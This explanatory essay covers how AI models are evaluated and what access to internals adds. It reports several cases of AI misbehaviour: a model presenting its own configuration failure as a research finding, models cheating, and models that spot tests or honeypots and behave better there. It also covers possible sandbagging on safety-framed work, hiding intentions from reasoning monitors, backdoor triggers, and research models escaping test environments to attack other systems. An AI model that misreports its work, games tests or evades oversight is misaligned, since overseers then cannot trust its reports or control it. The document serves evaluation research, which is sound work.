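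FrontierCode's scoring is closer to a maintainer's decision than SWE-bench's, but it doesn't record whether projects merged the patches. To test whether the scores predict merges, someone would have to submit patches from the same models to working projects and see whether the higher-scoring models had more accepted. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what the benchmark rewards. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, rated version 1.1 "Not enough info".

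Open-source projects may also be a poor guide to work inside companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on code licensed from private businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest solve rate, 38.8%. However, the benchmark has only ten tasks. Each combination of model and scaffold ran eight times on each task, which reduces the effect of chance but can't show how the model would do on other tasks.

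### Medical advice with a patient in between

In all these coding tests, the model works alone on a written task. A University of Oxford study led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, shows how much the results can change when an ordinary person does the task with the model's help. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

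The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

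People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. At naming conditions, they did worse.

The conversations explain the 60-point drop. When the models received the full scenario, they almost always named a relevant condition. In conversation with participants, they did so only about two thirds to three quarters of the time, partly because people left out important symptoms. The models also tended to suggest several possibilities, and participants often failed to pick out the right one, so about half of the correct suggestions were missing from the final answers. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

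An exam question leaves out both of these steps. Its writer has already chosen the relevant facts and stated them clearly, and the grader reads the model's answer directly, so no worried person has to understand it and act on it. The Oxford researchers also tried using a language model to play the patient in place of human participants. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted how people would do with each model.

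The participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own illness, so they may have paid less attention than real patients would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at medicine and may be better at asking for missing details. We can't tell from these figures how people would do with a current model. We can't tell from higher exam scores either, because the 2024 models already had little room to improve on this measure.

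### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. The model has to produce something an employer could use, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or a care plan. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

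GDPval addresses the complaint that exams written for people don't resemble their jobs. But it still gives the model a complete brief and one attempt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and revise the work after criticism. METR suspects that its finding about SWE-bench also applies to benchmarks like GDPval.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think GDPval should not have chosen fields by their share of the economy, because the most capable models are expensive and will have most of their effect in a few fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. An economist studying the whole labour market would want GDPval's spread of jobs, while an investor following the strongest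 models would probably prefer GDPx. An average over either set can still mislead an individual employer. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November but did badly at software engineering.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

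The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back for revision every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reader who accepted the report would have been worse off than with no report, however many other criteria it met.

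In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, even though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has some predictive value, since GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leaders in October, was also joint first on the index at the time. But no score on the index marks the point at which a model is good enough to replace an employee.

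These results slightly understate the models' abilities. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, much as OpenAI's registry collected questions that GPT-4 got wrong. An estimate of how much of the work is now automatic should include the removed tasks.

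### The cost of expert grading

All of these tests need experts, which makes them expensive. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. At that rate, 100 tasks take more than 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. Once the criteria exist, much of FrontierCode's grading can run automatically. On GDPval, experts have to judge every new model's work, and a single comparison takes more than an hour on average. Getting one expert opinion on each of 220 tasks therefore takes over 220 hours per model, and second opinions to check the first would add to that.

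OpenAI released 220 of the GDPval tasks and an automated grader. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). Anyone who relies on it should still have people check a sample of its grades.

Publishers of such tests can easily share the software and the criteria. The tasks are harder to share, because they may contain a client's data or, as with Real-SWE, code that belongs to someone else. They also become less useful once AI developers can train on them. Results are often easier to release than tasks. METR published the data from both of its trials with software developers, so anyone can redo the analysis without recruiting programmers.

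### A firm's own eval

A company is much better placed than a member of the public to find out whether a model can do a particular job. It has real cases, often knows how they turned out, and can put a price on mistakes. It can write private evals from those cases and run them with open software such as Inspect or Promptfoo. This is probably the strongest use of an open suite, because the questions come from the work that the score is supposed to predict.

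Suppose a company that manages rented flats receives 20,000 repair requests a year, 2,000 of them urgent. Missing an urgent request, such as a leak behind a wall, costs $600 on average. Treating a routine request as urgent costs $40 for an unnecessary evening call-out. The company pays staff $60,000 a year to sort the requests. They miss 3% of the urgent ones and treat 5% of the routine ones as urgent, so their mistakes cost another $72,000, for a total of $132,000.

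The company draws 400 urgent and 400 routine requests at random from last year's records, which show what the repair crew found each time. Running a model for a year would cost $2,000, so the estimate for each model is:

yearly cost = $2,000 + (2,000 × miss rate × $600) + (18,000 × false-alarm rate × $40)

The company decides in advance that a model passes only if this figure, plus the margin for sampling error, is below $132,000. Then it tests two models:

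| | Staff | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests missed | 3% | 5% (20 of 400) | 12% (48 of 400) |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% (16 of 400) | 2% (8 of 400) |
| Accuracy over a normal year | 95.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Yearly cost | $132,000 | $90,800 | $160,400 |
| Margin of error | | ±$29,000 | ±$39,000 |

Model B is the most accurate, but it is also the most expensive because it makes more of the costly kind of mistake. Model A passes, since even the top of its range is about $120,000. If the company had tested only 100 requests of each type and found the same percentages, the margin would have been ±$58,000, and Model A would have failed for lack of evidence.

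An average score can hide rare but serious errors, so the company might add a separate rule for gas leaks. If the sample contains 30 messages reporting leaks and Model A catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The company would need many more examples to rule that out, or it could keep sending any message that mentions gas to a person.

When a new model or snapshot comes out, the company can rerun the 800 requests in an afternoon. It should replace some of the requests every year, because its tenants' problems change and because a company that keeps picking the best of many models on the same requests will partly be picking the luckiest. Before relying on the chosen model, the company should run it alongside its staff for a few weeks, because the eval can't show whether staff will follow the model's labels or waste time checking them, just as the medical scenarios couldn't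 show what patients would do with a model's advice.

None of this would tell the public much about Model A. The result depends on the company's prices, and Model B would be cheaper if a missed request cost less than about $103. It also depends on the company's tenants and how they describe a leak. Outsiders can't check the grades without reading the tenants' messages, which the company has good reasons not to publish. A regulator who wants to know whether Model A is safe to release has to consider millions of users and every purpose they might have, and nobody has last year's records for all of that.

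## What access to internals would add

A regulator in that position could ask the developer for more than access to an endpoint. Training data, weights, training records and company data are useful for answering different questions, so what to request depends on what the regulator wants to find out.

### Searching the training data

The direct way to find out whether a model trained on a test is to search its training data for the test. Outsiders can do this only for fully open models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, which highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents containing them. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. Each step of a search halves the remaining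 range, so about 42 steps are enough for 4 trillion tokens.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether OLMo trained on the GSM-8K question about James and his letters. They could search the training data to see how many copies there are, whether the answer follows the question, and whether the page is a copy of the benchmark or a site that quotes it. The institute also publishes versions of the model saved during training, so the researcher could compare answers from before and after the model trained on that page. Michaelov and colleagues point out that researchers studying the effect of training data often need these intermediate versions as well as the data. As with OpenAI's search for GPT-4, finding nothing wouldn't prove that the data is clean.

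Open weights alone don't show whether a model was trained on test questions. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but not its training data. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The model scored 95.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, held before the cutoff, and 92.5% on the 2025 competition, held after it. The gap is about one question in 30, which is too small to suggest contamination.

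But OpenAI also trained the model on mathematics problems in a later stage, and these could have included the 2025 AIME problems, because it released the model six months after that competition. A researcher with the weights can measure the probability the model assigns to each problem, but this is only indirect evidence. Comparing the published order with random orders wouldn't work either, because AIME problems are arranged by increasing difficulty rather than arbitrarily. Only OpenAI can search its training data for the problems.

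### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model can score low on a black-box test even if it has the ability being tested. It may have refused, misread the required format, had poor tools or deliberately held back. Scores also depend on settings. For example, a keyword in the instructions to gpt-oss-120b sets how long it reasons before answering. With the same weights, the model scored 56.3% on the 2024 AIME at the low setting and 95.8% at the high one.

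Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. With black-box access, a tester can only try better prompts, settings and scaffolds. With the weights, a tester can also fine-tune the model on the task, and a little training is sometimes enough to change the result. One example is how well models follow instructions about how to write their private reasoning. This matters because a model with a lot of control over its reasoning could keep its plans out of the text that monitors read. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on small datasets tripled their average score on a different set of tasks, from 2.9% to 8.8%, though that is still low.

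If training on a few examples greatly improves a model's performance, the model probably had most of the ability already. Extensive training may instead have taught it something new. This distinction matters for understanding the model, but much less for judging the risk of releasing its weights, since an attacker could do the same training.

OpenAI had to consider such attackers before it released gpt-oss-120b, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It fine-tuned private copies of the model to imitate an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a large computing budget. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. It then trained one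 copy to browse the web and use biology data from human experts, and another to solve "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

The biology results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, all the models OpenAI compared scored above the human average of 40%. On questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, they all scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI concluded that neither copy of gpt-oss-120b reached "High" capability under its safety framework.

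This is much better evidence than a low score from the released model, which might have refused to answer. Its strength still depends on how hard OpenAI tried, and the company acknowledges that an attacker could use many other methods. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the work for OpenAI. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. Because the weights are public, other researchers can also try to get better performance from the model than OpenAI did.

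OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to OpenAI's fine-tuned copy. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those other models or let them browse the web, so they might have scored higher with the same treatment. This strengthens OpenAI's argument that its model added little, but it also means that existing open-weight models may pose more risk than their scores indicate.

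### Looking at the model's calculations

Activations are the numbers a model computes between a prompt and its answer. The last step is a probability for every possible next token, and most closed endpoints don't return even that. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work as stuffing and water wouldn't, but the model's most likely word may be neither. A researcher therefore has to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" to find out whether the model distinguishes the possible from the impossible. Asking the model to write down its probabilities isn't enough, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

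*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists tests that become possible as an evaluator's access increases. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model is making up an answer. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. This can provide evidence that a pattern in the activations causes a behaviour, while a probe can show only that they are correlated.

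Access to internals is most useful when the behaviour is too rare to find by trial and error. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a black-box tester is very unlikely to guess the right one. Tlaie and Farrell suggest looking for unusual patterns in the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input or each weight. This could narrow the search, but finding none would not prove that the model has no backdoor.

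Evaluators can do this work without their own copy of the weights. What Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access lets them run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. A secure enclave could protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluators'.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group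 scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of long tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 alignment evals, which test whether a model behaves as it should, and 36 capability evals, which test what it can do. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, meaning a planted opportunity to misbehave. Telling the two kinds of eval apart is different from telling tests from real use, but a model that can recognise a honeypot could behave well in the tests meant to catch bad behaviour.

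Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test scenarios, then

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b

If b = 5% and r = 80%, testers would see misbehaviour only 1% of the time. They can't calculate b from that rate unless they know r, and the model's answers don't reveal r.

A model can recognise a test more easily if the test has been published. Its training data may include the scenarios, papers that describe them, and forum posts about how earlier models behaved. The model could then recognise the style of the test even if the tester rewrote every scenario. Keeping a test private avoids this, but it protects less against recognition than against contamination, because an unpublished scenario can still look fake.

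A model may also perform differently depending on the stated purpose of the work. For example, it might do worse on tasks framed as safety research than on the same tasks framed as research into making models more capable, without indicating this in its output. Such a gap wouldn't show that the model thought it was being tested. An outsider could look for the gap through an endpoint by giving the model two versions of each task, but only someone with versions of the model saved during training could find out when it appeared.

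A model's unedited reasoning sometimes explains its behaviour. METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning when it assessed the model in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of this reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

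Reasoning text is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to hide things in it. OpenAI found that models could learn to conceal their intentions and still misbehave if training penalised "bad thoughts" in their reasoning, so it did not directly penalise such thoughts when training gpt-oss. With a closed model, outsiders have to ask the developer whether it took the same precaution.

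A model might also detect a test without writing anything about it, in which case researchers have to look at its activations. They can find a pattern that distinguishes activations in tests from those in real conversations, then suppress it while the model works. When Anthropic used a method of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising that the scenarios were artificial.

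Researchers can be less sure what such an experiment suppresses. The pattern may also represent fiction or general caution, and weakening either could change how the model behaves. They also can't be sure they have removed all of the model's awareness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for researchers to validate indicators based on a model's internal workings before they are treated as safety measures.

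### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | tokens 1 to i − 1)

N is the number of tokens in the text. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

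In 2023 OpenAI published a chart of GPT-4's loss that hid how much computation the model had taken. In November 2026 its chief scientist released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

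Outsiders can't calculate a model's loss through an ordinary endpoint, because it doesn't return the probability of text that the user supplies. The endpoint also serves the finished model, whose probabilities have changed since pretraining. And the text has to be new to the model, which outsiders can't check without the training data. In 2023, OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders couldn't reproduce that figure even with the weights.

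The record of loss shows where OpenAI's progress came from, which test scores could not. Scores rose steeply between 2023 and late 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

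Pretraining then began to improve quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The earlier rate averages an initial drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long period of little change, so the contrast partly reflects how slowly pretraining had been improving.

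In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the jump happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research to one model at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model in similar terms. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is instead speeding up the research itself, the fast decline could continue. The loss figures so far fit both explanations.

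Comparisons between models also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same text a total log-probability of −1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.11, although they predict the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, it understates how much later models improved on GPT-4. OpenAI also admits that it had little unseen text to measure with.

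Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's proposal to base limits on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

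Outsiders can estimate how much the measure misses for open-weight models, because they can run the base models on any text they choose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for closed models.

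### What METR found inside Anthropic

Some questions are about the company more than any one model. From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

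METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

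METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Public scores can show that a company has sped up, but not why. The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in the public version of the index and resembles one that OpenAI's models had in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Internal records of what Anthropic changed, and when, could help distinguish this explanation from METR's.

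Readers can't see most of those records. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't redo the analysis.

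Full access might not have settled the matter either, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But other experts could have debated those interpretations if they had seen the evidence.

The access did let METR check a public statement Anthropic made in August, that AI was speeding up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July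 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Testing the models through an endpoint could not have revealed the difference between the public and private versions.

### The least access each question needs

For each question, the table lists the least access that could provide good evidence, though that evidence will not always make the answer certain. The rows on solving a problem, measuring accuracy and explaining behaviour follow Michaelov and colleagues.

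| Question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Can the model solve this problem at all? | An ordinary endpoint, if someone can check the solution |
| How accurate is the model on this test? | An endpoint with a fixed snapshot and no hidden changes |
| How likely did the model think an answer it didn't give? | Log-probabilities for text the tester supplies |
| Did the developer train the model on these questions? | The training data, or a search of it that the developer allows |
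| What could an attacker train the model to do? | The weights, or permission to fine-tune the model without restrictions |
| Did the model suspect a test? | Its unedited reasoning, or its activations if it wrote nothing down |
| Which internal process causes a behaviour? | Activations that the tester can read and change, and sometimes training data or code |
| When in training did a behaviour appear? | Versions of the model saved during training |
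| How well does the base model predict new text? | Log-probabilities from the base model, and text known to be absent from its training data |
| Is AI speeding up the developer's own research? | Company data on staff, computing, AI use and unreleased models |

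## The argument over testing and disclosure

A developer shouldn't necessarily have to provide whatever access would answer a question about its model. Access to internals puts the developer's secrets at risk, and a customer choosing a product doesn't need the same evidence as a scientist or a government.

### Judging systems by their results

One argument for relying on tests is that they measure what most people need to know. A hospital buying a program that reads scans wants to know how often it misses a tumour, and knowing the number of weights wouldn't help. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) similarly argues that a developer may be able to explain to another developer how a system reaches its decisions, but that the system's users would learn nothing from that explanation.

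*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to law. If a rule requires an outcome, the regulator only has to check whether the system achieved it, just as it would for a person. If a rule requires something vaguer, such as reasonable care, the most workable standard may be that the system does at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for saying so little about GPT-4, and both have some merit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, cites an estimate that better designs and methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. A company that published its methods would therefore give rivals something valuable, and details of its safeguards could help people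 get around them. The paper also mentions a less respectable motive for secrecy about training data, which can protect a developer from copyright claims.

However, these are mostly reasons not to publish. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the same material from a regulator who must keep it confidential.

Relying on tests also assumes that the results carry over to real use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for safety benchmarks, which regulators would like to use the way they use crash tests. Crash test results carry over because a car obeys the same physics in the laboratory and on the road. A language model's answers depend on billions of learned correlations, so a good test result does not guarantee a good result in situations the test left out. The standard of human performance is also often hard to apply because most human activities have no agreed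 measure of performance, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concedes.

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) defend a version of performance-based oversight that avoids much of this objection. They want governments to keep evaluating AI systems while they are in use, and they argue that existing law on performance measurement and procurement gives governments the authority to do so. They think static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world.

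Monitoring conversations should work well for common errors with clear outcomes, but much less well for rare disasters. If n monitored conversations contain no serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3/n. After a million conversations without serious harm, that limit is 3 per million, or 300 cases a day for a product with 100 million conversations a day. Monitoring is also inadequate for harms that must not happen even once, because it counts them only after they occur.

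Governments that rely on benchmarks could at least demand openness about them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that a company using a benchmark to claim compliance should have to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and how those writers were paid, and when the benchmark was last updated. The questions in current use could stay private.

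### Why critics want more than an endpoint

Stephen Casper and colleagues gave the best-known answer in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. One of their arguments is that a model's good behaviour is more reassuring if the auditor also understands the reasons for it, according to a summary by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. An auditor who sees only a model's answers can report a failure, but often can't tell what caused it or whether the developer's fix removed the cause.

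The organisation now called METR made a more specific argument in a comment that appears in NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, part of a US government report. Thieves who stole a model's weights could do far more with the model than an ordinary user can, so auditors measuring that danger need the same access the thieves would have.

Timing is also a problem, because an outsider can run an open suite only on a model that has an endpoint, and by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, gives the companies credit for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered or verified it. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's systems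 attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Developers worry that an auditor with access to the weights could leak them or have them stolen. Apollo thinks this concern is serious but solvable, since auditors could run their analyses without being able to copy the model.

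A better reply is that black-box access is often enough to establish a fault. If a chatbot tells a user with symptoms of bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room, the transcript is enough evidence. The critics have a stronger case when a developer claims that a model is safe, because no number of good answers rules out a bad one that the tester failed to provoke.

In 2023 the language-processing researcher Anna Rogers made a related argument about scientific papers, which had begun comparing new methods with GPT-4 as they had once compared them with BERT, an open model from Google. Willison quotes her proposed rule in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences in the field, has since adopted a similar rule and tells reviewers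 not to ask for comparisons with closed models.

Rogers's rule would let a paper leave out the best system and make an inferior method look impressive, but it only stops reviewers from requiring the comparison. Authors can still include it. Her claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" in scientific publications goes too far, because researchers have learned a good deal about closed products from outside, including how two versions of GPT-4 differed.

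*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) extends the criticism to claims that language models can derive new science. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding is new, they can't repeat the work once the model has changed, and reports often leave out the exchanges between the model and its users. The objection about training data is strong for familiar tasks. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a graphics language, but Bucknall and his co-authors note that its training data may have contained many similar drawings of animals. The objection is much weaker for a problem that nobody had solved. If a computer has checked the proof, the proof is correct, and there was no published solution for the model to copy. The missing exchanges still matter because readers can't tell how much of the work the model did without them.

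### Matching the access to the claim

Michaelov and colleagues try to settle such disputes one inference at a time. They describe three problems with closed models. The versioning problem is that the system behind a name can change or disappear. The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. The information restriction problem is that an endpoint returns text but not the probabilities and internal states that many studies need. Whether these problems matter depends on the researcher's aim:

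| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
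| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

The claim "this endpoint passed these questions in May" describes a past event involving whatever system was behind the endpoint at the time. A tester can support it even if the model is closed, by publishing the questions, answers, grades, date and snapshot name. Changing "passed" to "passes" turns the claim into a prediction, and the versioning problem then applies.

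The claim "This model can reason about law" needs far more support. It attributes the answer to the language model, but the product may have looked up the statute with a search tool. Michaelov and colleagues also treat work on the general capabilities behind a behaviour as a kind of explanation, so all three problems apply. Downloading the weights would solve them, but the claim could still be false. The researcher might need the training data to rule out that the model had memorised the answers, and would need evidence that the questions measure legal reasoning. Michaelov and colleagues say that an open model can't guarantee a valid test.

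*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. In the legal case, the claim is about reasoning and the test was a set of exam questions, so the two don't match without further argument.

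Outsiders can't test whether scale caused an ability in GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or how much computation it used. Those two numbers wouldn't be enough anyway, because GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in its data and training method as well as its size, and any of these could explain the improvement.

A proper test needs models that differ only in scale. EleutherAI's Pythia models come close, because they range widely in size but were trained on the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI published the data, the code and many intermediate versions. Repeating the training from different random starting points would strengthen the result by showing how much runs differ by chance. But the Pythia models are tiny by current standards, so the result might not hold for a commercial model. The commercial model's developer could run the experiment at full scale,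 but outsiders would have to trust its report.

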